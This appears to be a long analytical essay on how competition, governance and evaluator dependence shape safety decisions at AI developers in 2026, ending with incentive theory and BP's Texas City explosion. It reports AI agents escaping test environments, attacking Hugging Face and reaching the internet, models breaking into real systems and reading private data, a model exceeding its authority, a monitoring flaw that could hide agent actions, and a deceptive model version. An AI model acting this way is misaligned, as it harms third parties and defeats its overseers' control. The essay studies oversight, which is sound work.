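Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only after confirming that the overall danger had changed, and that it would announce the decision. Less than a year later, Anthropic loosened its own safety framework further than OpenAI had.

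Anthropic's original framework, from 2023, included a promise to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped this promise. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but nonbinding. The article also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same month as the change. Another newsletter, Memorandum, reports that under the replacement rule, Anthropic would consider pausing only if it was both the leading developer and facing a material risk of catastrophe.

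Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." He argues that a company that pauses alone does not stop its rivals. If those rivals are less careful, they will build the most powerful models, so the pause could make the world more dangerous.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which every developer probably believes about itself. Anthropic also has a large financial interest in the answer. A pause can also influence other developers. OpenAI and Google adopted safety frameworks in the months after Anthropic published its first, so its promises had some effect beyond the company.

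The new rule also rarely applies in a close race. Only one developer can lead at a time, and TechCentral.ie reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. If all three companies adopted Anthropic's rule, at least two would always be free to continue, and when the three were level the rule might not bind any of them, though the danger could be the same in every case.

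This is the clearest written evidence that competition changed a safety rule at an AI developer. Kaplan publicly gave competition as the reason, whereas Boeing kept its concerns about training costs out of its description of MCAS to the FAA. It is less clear how far the motive was financial. Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier to earn money, but also because it thinks it can influence how others build AI. The fundraising in the same month may be a coincidence, since companies usually take a long time to revise such policies. The change removed a rule that could have delayed a model until the safeguards were ready, but it did not shorten any particular test.

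### A resignation and a faster schedule

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He added that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. With a record stock market listing two months away, he probably gave up a lot of money, which is good evidence that he was sincere. His resignation is weaker evidence about testing time, because he mainly objected to the race to build more powerful AI.

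Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work. This finding supports part of Coxon's concern.

Faster development can squeeze safety work even if nobody decides to cut it. Suppose that testing a model properly takes six weeks. A company that finishes a new model every six months must spend about a quarter of the year testing. If it finishes one every three months, it must spend nearly half the year testing, and a delay in one test is more likely to run into the next. Managers who keep the same number of testers may come to see six weeks as too long, although the work per model has not changed.

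Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models could arrive so quickly that it might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said its models increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research," and that it may become worse at measuring whether they behave as intended. AI could speed up testing as well as development, but a flawed model might then be checking its successors.

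Companies selling shares list every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over one they left out, so the warnings are not admissions that Anthropic has already run out of time. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, argues that Anthropic understated the danger to sound like a normal company. He thinks it also understated how much it is willing to pay for safety.

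### When developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work several times in 2026, which suggests that they do not always put speed first. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the July attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also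 moved resources to safety work.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, six days after it restarted the large run. Two days before the release, it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, its highest risk category, and it restricted access to the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The delay was short for a model at that level, although the restrictions may have been more useful than a longer wait.

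On September 20, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed both on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used this pause to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found badly configured services and previously unknown software flaws, and used them to escape their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed. Many of them had probably been there in August, when it decided it was safe to restart the large run. The first pause was evidently too short or focused on the wrong things.

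Doubts about OpenAI's safeguards remained after the second pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

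Anthropic's incidents also began with a mistake in a test environment, where an outside company had left internet access open. Four models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. One of them gained administrator access, collected login details and read a person's private information. Anadolu Agency reported that the exercises dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the first break-ins until the end of July. It then halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

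Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

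| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Before or after an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The July attack and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | After |
| Anthropic halts cybersecurity tests and some training for several weeks | Models broke into outside systems | After |
| Anthropic delays training a new model by over a month | Concern about theft | Before, as far as is known |
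| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model reached the internet | After |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Before release, but soon after other incidents |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Before release |

Three of the six decisions came after models had got out of their test environments. Stopping at that point is still better than what happened with the 737 MAX, which kept flying for more than four months after the first crash. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped even though their incidents are not known to have killed anyone.

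The earlier decisions are more valuable as evidence but harder to interpret. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about a week after the September incident, when another escape would have been especially embarrassing. Anthropic's delay protected the public, because a thief could use a stolen model without its safeguards, but it also protected the company's most valuable property. Zuckerberg's account of the Muse delay helped him argue against a slowdown. The companies may have been sincere, but the pauses are a poor test of what they would do if safety were clearly bad for business.

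### What the pauses cost

OpenAI is using up about $123 million in cash a day ($45 billion a year), more than 200 times the daily rent BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon. Over 11 days, that is about $1.4 billion. The September pause probably cost less than that, because OpenAI continued to serve its customers and would have spent much of the money anyway. OpenAI lost the use of some of its computers for training and some of its lead over rivals.

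The pauses do not seem to have done OpenAI much commercial harm. *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that by December the company expected $35 billion in revenue for the year, 16 percent more than it had previously forecast. Raising money was harder. OpenAI lowered its goal from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and was struggling to reach even that. Tom's Hardware attributes the difficulty to the company's spending and losses, not to its safety decisions. OpenAI may still have expected investors to dislike the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, which came out during the fundraising. If so, the decision was riskier financially, and therefore more impressive, than a pause at a quieter time would have been.

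Anthropic's delay of more than a month could have been expensive because the company depends so heavily on recent models. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, or about 13 percent growth a month. If all this growth came from new models and the delay pushed it back by exactly one month, revenue would be about 12 percent lower, or roughly $2 billion a quarter, for as long as Anthropic remained a month behind.

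This estimate is probably too high, since some growth comes from new customers for existing models, and Anthropic could make up time later. A company with $132 billion in cash could easily afford the loss. The larger risk is losing customers. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average about four months behind paid ones, according to the research institute Epoch AI, so a month's delay could use up a quarter of that lead.

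Some safety work costs Anthropic money without delaying any model. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them.

Purdue also kept selling while it investigated suspicious doctors. The comparison is imperfect because some of Anthropic's customers may have broken commercial terms without endangering anyone. Anthropic also disclosed the figure to investors and expects the share to fall as it enforces its rules better. But like Purdue, Anthropic has a financial reason to investigate slowly.

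### Amodei's promise at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. In a message that day, quoted by Hindustan Times, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a narrower commitment. He concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. This is ordinarily compatible with Amodei's promise, since a company can spend an extra month securing one model without slowing its research as a whole. But if a model failed a safety test while a rival was ahead, Amodei's promise would require Anthropic to wait, and the framework it adopted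 in February would not. No such case has become public.

The listing may make waiting harder. Anthropic will now have to report its results every quarter, and investors will compare them with analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met such forecasts. Amodei argues that the money from the listing strengthens the company's resolve, and a company with more cash does have less need to hurry. The founders' control of 50.1 percent of the votes will also protect him from impatient shareholders. But customers can leave if a rival has a better model. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, the successful offering would also increase the pressure on OpenAI to list soon.

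In a television interview on the day of the listing, Amodei compared AI's help with research to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models "in the right way." That would leave much more room for safety work than driving at 200, but the company would still be moving 50% faster than before.

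## Could the people who check AI developers be captured?

No US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, whereas the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX and the FDA could have refused to approve OxyContin. Developers' own staff and outsiders they invite do most of the checking. Regulatory capture usually happens gradually, but most of the people who check AI developers have depended on those companies from the start.

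### Who checks AI developers now

A developer's safety staff test its models under its safety framework. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they advise senior executives, who decide whether to release a model and answer to a board of directors. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR examine some models by invitation. Governments also test some models, but in the West only the European Union can require developers to allow it.

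| Who checks | Who pays them | Who decides what they see | Who decides what they publish | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety staff | The developer | The developer | The developer | No, they advise executives |
| The developer's board | The developer | The board, which has a legal right to company records | The board | Yes |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic | METR, apart from some redactions | No |
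| The UK's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | The institute, within that agreement | No |
| The European Commission | Taxpayers | The Commission, by law | The Commission | Yes, within the EU |

Safety staff know the most about a new model, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Boeing's representatives at least had a formal duty to the FAA as well as to their employer. An AI researcher whose managers ignore a warning can do little except resign. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as writing that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough."

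OpenAI also fired three safety researchers around that time. Mowshowitz describes the company as "feeling forced" to fire them. The dismissals alone don't prove that OpenAI was punishing dissent, but they may have made other staff more cautious about disagreeing with their managers.

### Who controls the boards

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures that are meant to stop investors from overriding safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against the public good. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not the people a dangerous model might harm.

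Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, intending it to eventually choose most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. But the founders hold a special class of share, and Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that these shares will let them largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will gain control only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

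The trust's one power that bears directly on safety is to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, the company's regular assessments of how dangerous its models are. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not used this power on the August 2026 report. The trustees may have thought it unnecessary because METR was already reviewing parts of that report, but METR had agreed the terms of its review with Anthropic's managers.

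The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the OpenAI company and owned about 26 percent of it after a restructuring in October 2025. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, which is more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. But almost all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a delay that hurt the company would also leave less money for the foundation's charitable work.

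In November 2023, the board of the foundation's predecessor, the OpenAI nonprofit, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its employees.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI agreed within days. But both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as October 5, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

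The companies reasonably worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR's *Updates* mentions that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But to judge how dangerous a model is, an evaluator often needs the information that is most valuable to a competitor.

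By mid-October, Anthropic had accepted more openness. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing access. Six of them received office space, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they could not see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing what they cover.

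This was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or block it altogether. Anthropic did neither, but a reader of a favorable review could not have known whether Anthropic would have let an unfavorable one appear.

Other evaluators still have fewer rights than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio to a higher tier after the review. Checking that a new partner can keep secrets before sharing more is sensible, but the arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

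Anthropic compared the embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away, and the inspectors' agency can order it to change. Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. The FAA had about 45 people overseeing Boeing and still misunderstood MCAS. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six evaluators would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

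### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most important work on Anthropic so far began before the embedding and is separate from it. Over 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave the researchers test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and staff surveys, and let them interview about 15 employees.

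The researchers compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that the increase did not come from Anthropic adding computing power faster. They also attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but were less certain of this because AI's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

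In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If that were true of all their work, Anthropic should have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Employees probably overestimate the benefit, or AI speeds up tasks that were not holding the research back.

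Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they favor the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

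METR revealed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In August, the company said publicly that the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold. In the private version of its report, it put the speedup just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

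In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the later assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic writes this threshold and measures whether it has crossed it, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision of the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

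METR has also criticized Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing with its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It found that the report did not adequately support the claim, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

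A captured evaluator would not have written these reviews. But they are a fairly weak test of independence, because none of them delayed or blocked a product. The finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast may even have attracted investors. METR published it on November 5, shortly before the company listed its shares, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan.

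An evaluator's advice against releasing a model would be a harder test. Something close to this happened in May 2025, when Apollo Research, another evaluator, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it was too inclined to deceive people. Anthropic released a later version and published Apollo's advice. This is encouraging, although Anthropic alone decided whether the later version was good enough to release.

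Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. It found a fourth in August only because its staff were assembling transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

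### Dependence on access

The FAA depended on Boeing to explain MCAS, and AI evaluators depend on developers for almost everything they know about unreleased models. This dependence is the most likely cause of capture, because an evaluator who upsets a developer may not be invited back.

METR and Redwood Research experienced this pressure when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted confidential information.

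The two groups stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that a fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. The evaluators softened their own judgments, perhaps only slightly, to protect their access to future investigations, without OpenAI having to threaten them. It was honest of them to admit this, but evaluators who don't notice that they are making the same compromise can't disclose it.

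Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These conditions would bind a developer only if it agreed to them or a legislature imposed them. If Anthropic withdraws METR's access, METR can at least publish a complaint, which would embarrass Anthropic because it publicly cites outside evaluation as a reason to trust it.

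### Money and jobs

Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it could withstand a dispute with a developer. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give METR free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

However, donations can't support every evaluator. The Stack reported that Anthropic had offered to fund outside organizations to develop evaluations because, Anthropic said, the supply was limited. Such evaluations can be useful, but a developer is unlikely to keep paying for ones that delay its products.

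Donations could also become a source of influence. Anthropic's co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei were together worth about $45 billion after the first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times, and 80 percent of that would be more than 500 times METR's $71 million. Some of the money may go to AI safety groups. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate, but an evaluator that owns no shares could still rely on gifts from people who became rich through those companies.

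People already move between the evaluators, the companies and the government. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but resigned in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. There is no sign that he favored any of them. Few people had his expertise, so a rule against such moves would have left the government with less qualified staff.

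Such moves still raise the same question as Curtis Wright's move from the FDA to Purdue. Embedded evaluators would be especially attractive recruits because they know a company's research from the inside. They would also be expensive to keep, since a nonprofit cannot offer shares in a company worth $1.75 trillion.

### What governments can require

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page accord does not specify how to conduct the reviews. Trump called it "morally binding," though no court can enforce it. Each company can still choose its own evaluators and negotiate the terms.

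State legislators have tried to go further, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with several bills. California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state license private organizations to certify developers' safety. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits, which would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Shipowners had the same choice among the classification societies that Rasmussen criticized.

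California legislators proposed in AB 1405 that AI auditors enroll with the state and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. This could help expose a corrupt auditor, but it would do less about an honest auditor who needs the developer's goodwill.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, more than 300 times the $3.1 million fine the FAA proposed for Boeing in 2025.

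It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers. It also needs people who understand the models, and it gets technical help from METR. METR also advises developers on their safety frameworks and works with the British and American governments. The Minerals Management Service had too few engineers to regulate offshore drilling. METR's help may spare the Commission that shortage, but if METR misjudged a danger, several governments might repeat its error.

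### Why developers support some of the rules

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it. Companies usually resist regulation, but Anthropic's support may be only limited evidence of sincerity, because it already published a safety framework and the law mainly stopped its rivals from doing less. Legislators had also removed a requirement for outside audits, which would have cost developers more.

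Anthropic has opposed the industry's wishes to its own disadvantage. In 2025, its lobbying against a Republican plan to suspend state AI laws annoyed the Trump administration, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. Critics said the company was using safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its own valuation.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 is harder to judge. After it leaked, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that it would override much state law and make it very difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In a long reply, Amodei listed decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were costly and does not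 think the company was scheming. But he doubts that the bill was clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

By October 2025, parts of the AI industry had set up political funds to influence elections, and OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than previously known, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was behind its critics. Even so, the subpoenas might make a small nonprofit hesitate to criticize OpenAI again.

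A developer's support for a law therefore reveals little about its motives, because good faith and self-interest often recommend the same law. The provisions it tries to remove from the law are more informative. If a company agrees to publish its plans but opposes giving any outsider the power to stop a release, it keeps the most important decision for itself. Purdue and 24 other drug companies did something similar when they wrote the common safety plan for opioids and left out mandatory training for doctors.

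### A shared outlook

Overseers can be captured without money or threats if they come to see the world as the company does. METR and Anthropic's safety staff come from a small community worried about extreme risks from AI. METR has advised developers on safety frameworks and publicly supported the idea in September 2023, the month Anthropic adopted the first one. It therefore assesses companies under a system it helped design.

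So far, this shared outlook does not seem to have made METR lenient about catastrophic risks. Its estimate of Anthropic's progress was higher than the company's public one, and its researchers had not expected so much acceleration. People who believe that AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to look hard for evidence of that danger.

Evaluators' outlook may matter more for the dangers that nobody examines. METR concentrates on AI systems that act on their own or speed up research, and Anthropic's August risk report covered those dangers and chemical and biological weapons. The report did not include cyberattacks among its main threat models, which Mowshowitz found odd. Yet the most serious AI incidents of 2026 were all computer break-ins. Robinson's worries about OpenAI also concerned harms more ordinary than human extinction. An evaluator who accepts a developer's list of dangers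 can assess every item honestly and still miss the danger that causes harm.

### How auditors could stay independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for avoiding these problems. It proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, much as accountants verify a company's finances. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would also cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, which would fill some of the gaps left by METR and Anthropic.

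Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against capture. Auditors would have to disclose their financial links to developers. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, every developer could pay a fee into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire the auditors.

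They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Without this oversight, lenient auditors would tend to win business, because customers cannot easily tell a strict audit from a lenient one. The accounting model has only partly succeeded. Companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them, and accounting scandals have continued.

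The plan ranks audits in four levels of assurance. At the first, the best the industry had achieved by January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and depend less on the company's statements. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably comes closest to this level. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither of the top two is technically feasible yet. If a developer misled its auditors as thoroughly as Purdue misled the DEA, they might not find out.

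Many of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI or could earn money from auditing it, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from the plan. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, and few other people know enough to write them. The larger obstacle is that most of the protections depend on somebody with authority over the developers. A developer could adopt all of them voluntarily today, but could also withdraw as soon as an audit threatened an important release.

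## How can targets and bonuses hide growing danger?

Even an honest auditor relies heavily on the numbers a company collects, and companies tend to collect the numbers they use to set pay. A target can draw effort away from safety work that nobody measures. Managers may then see good results on the target and conclude that all is well.

### Why stronger pay can mean less care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the economic study of bonuses from employees with one task to employees with several, only some of which the employer can measure. They concluded that a bonus affects which tasks people do as well as how hard they work. Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. In 1989, a teacher in South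 Carolina gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Suppose a worker divides 10 hours between producing goods and checking them for faults. The employer pays b for each hour of output. It pays nothing for checking, but the worker cares about doing the job properly and values h hours of checking at 6√h. The worker then chooses h to maximize

b(10 − h) + 6√h.

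An extra hour of checking costs b in lost pay and adds 3/√h in satisfaction. The two are equal when h = (3/b)².

| Pay per hour of output (b) | Hours of checking | Hours of output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 27 |

The worker cares as much about checking in the last row as in the first, but each hour of checking now costs three times as much in lost pay. The employer sees output rise ninefold but does not see the hours of checking fall by eight-ninths unless somebody records them.

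Suppose the chance of an accident each month is 1 percent divided by the number of hours spent checking. Cutting checking from nine hours to one then raises that chance from 0.11 percent to 1 percent. The next year would still have an 89 percent chance of passing without an accident, and would probably set a record for output.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how much an employer should pay for the measured task. In the simplest case, where the employer can measure output perfectly, the best rate is

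B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more output, and B₂ is the value of a little more checking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking that each extra unit of output displaces. The more valuable the displaced checking, the lower the bonus should be. If a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus can be zero, in which case the employer should pay a fixed wage. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, as most employees do.

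An employer can also inspect the quality of the work, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Many firms divide tasks this way when they set up a safety department, but a separate inspector helps only if the production staff cannot ignore the inspector's findings.

The paper's evidence is mostly indirect. At fast-food chains, for example, managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus based on sales or profits, while franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales. This fits the theory, since a franchisee also benefits from looking after the restaurant, but the difference could have other causes. Documents from a company that paid for one kind of safety and neglected another are better evidence.

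### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and an alarm failed to go off. Liquid then shot out of a tall stack, and its vapor exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and injured another 180 people.

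The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the refinery's bonus plan weighted cost at 50 percent and safety at only 10 percent. The report draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. In 2003 and 2004, the plan measured safety only by the rate of recordable injuries, and BP's version of this rate counted a death the same as any other injury.

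The refinery did measure process safety. For example, it tracked the share of corrective actions from hazard reviews and investigations that its staff had completed. This share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. The refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 to 607 a year.

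This closely matches the economists' prediction, but the evidence comes from one refinery over two years. BP was also under pressure to cut costs at Texas City and kept changing the site's leaders, and either could have delayed repairs without any change to the bonuses.

There is stronger evidence that the injury rate hid the danger. In 2004, the refinery had three major accidents, which killed three workers and included a fire that caused $30 million in damage. That July, the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. BP raised the site's bonuses despite the deaths. A senior safety executive at BP later said that leaders had considered intervening further but did not because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery wrote to supervisors that its safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever."

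Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery in late 2004 had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the workers closest to the equipment. Some employees thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts." The consultants noticed that injuries immediately counted for or against managers, while the consequences of neglecting equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch." An annual bonus can therefore reward a manager for savings that cause problems for a successor.

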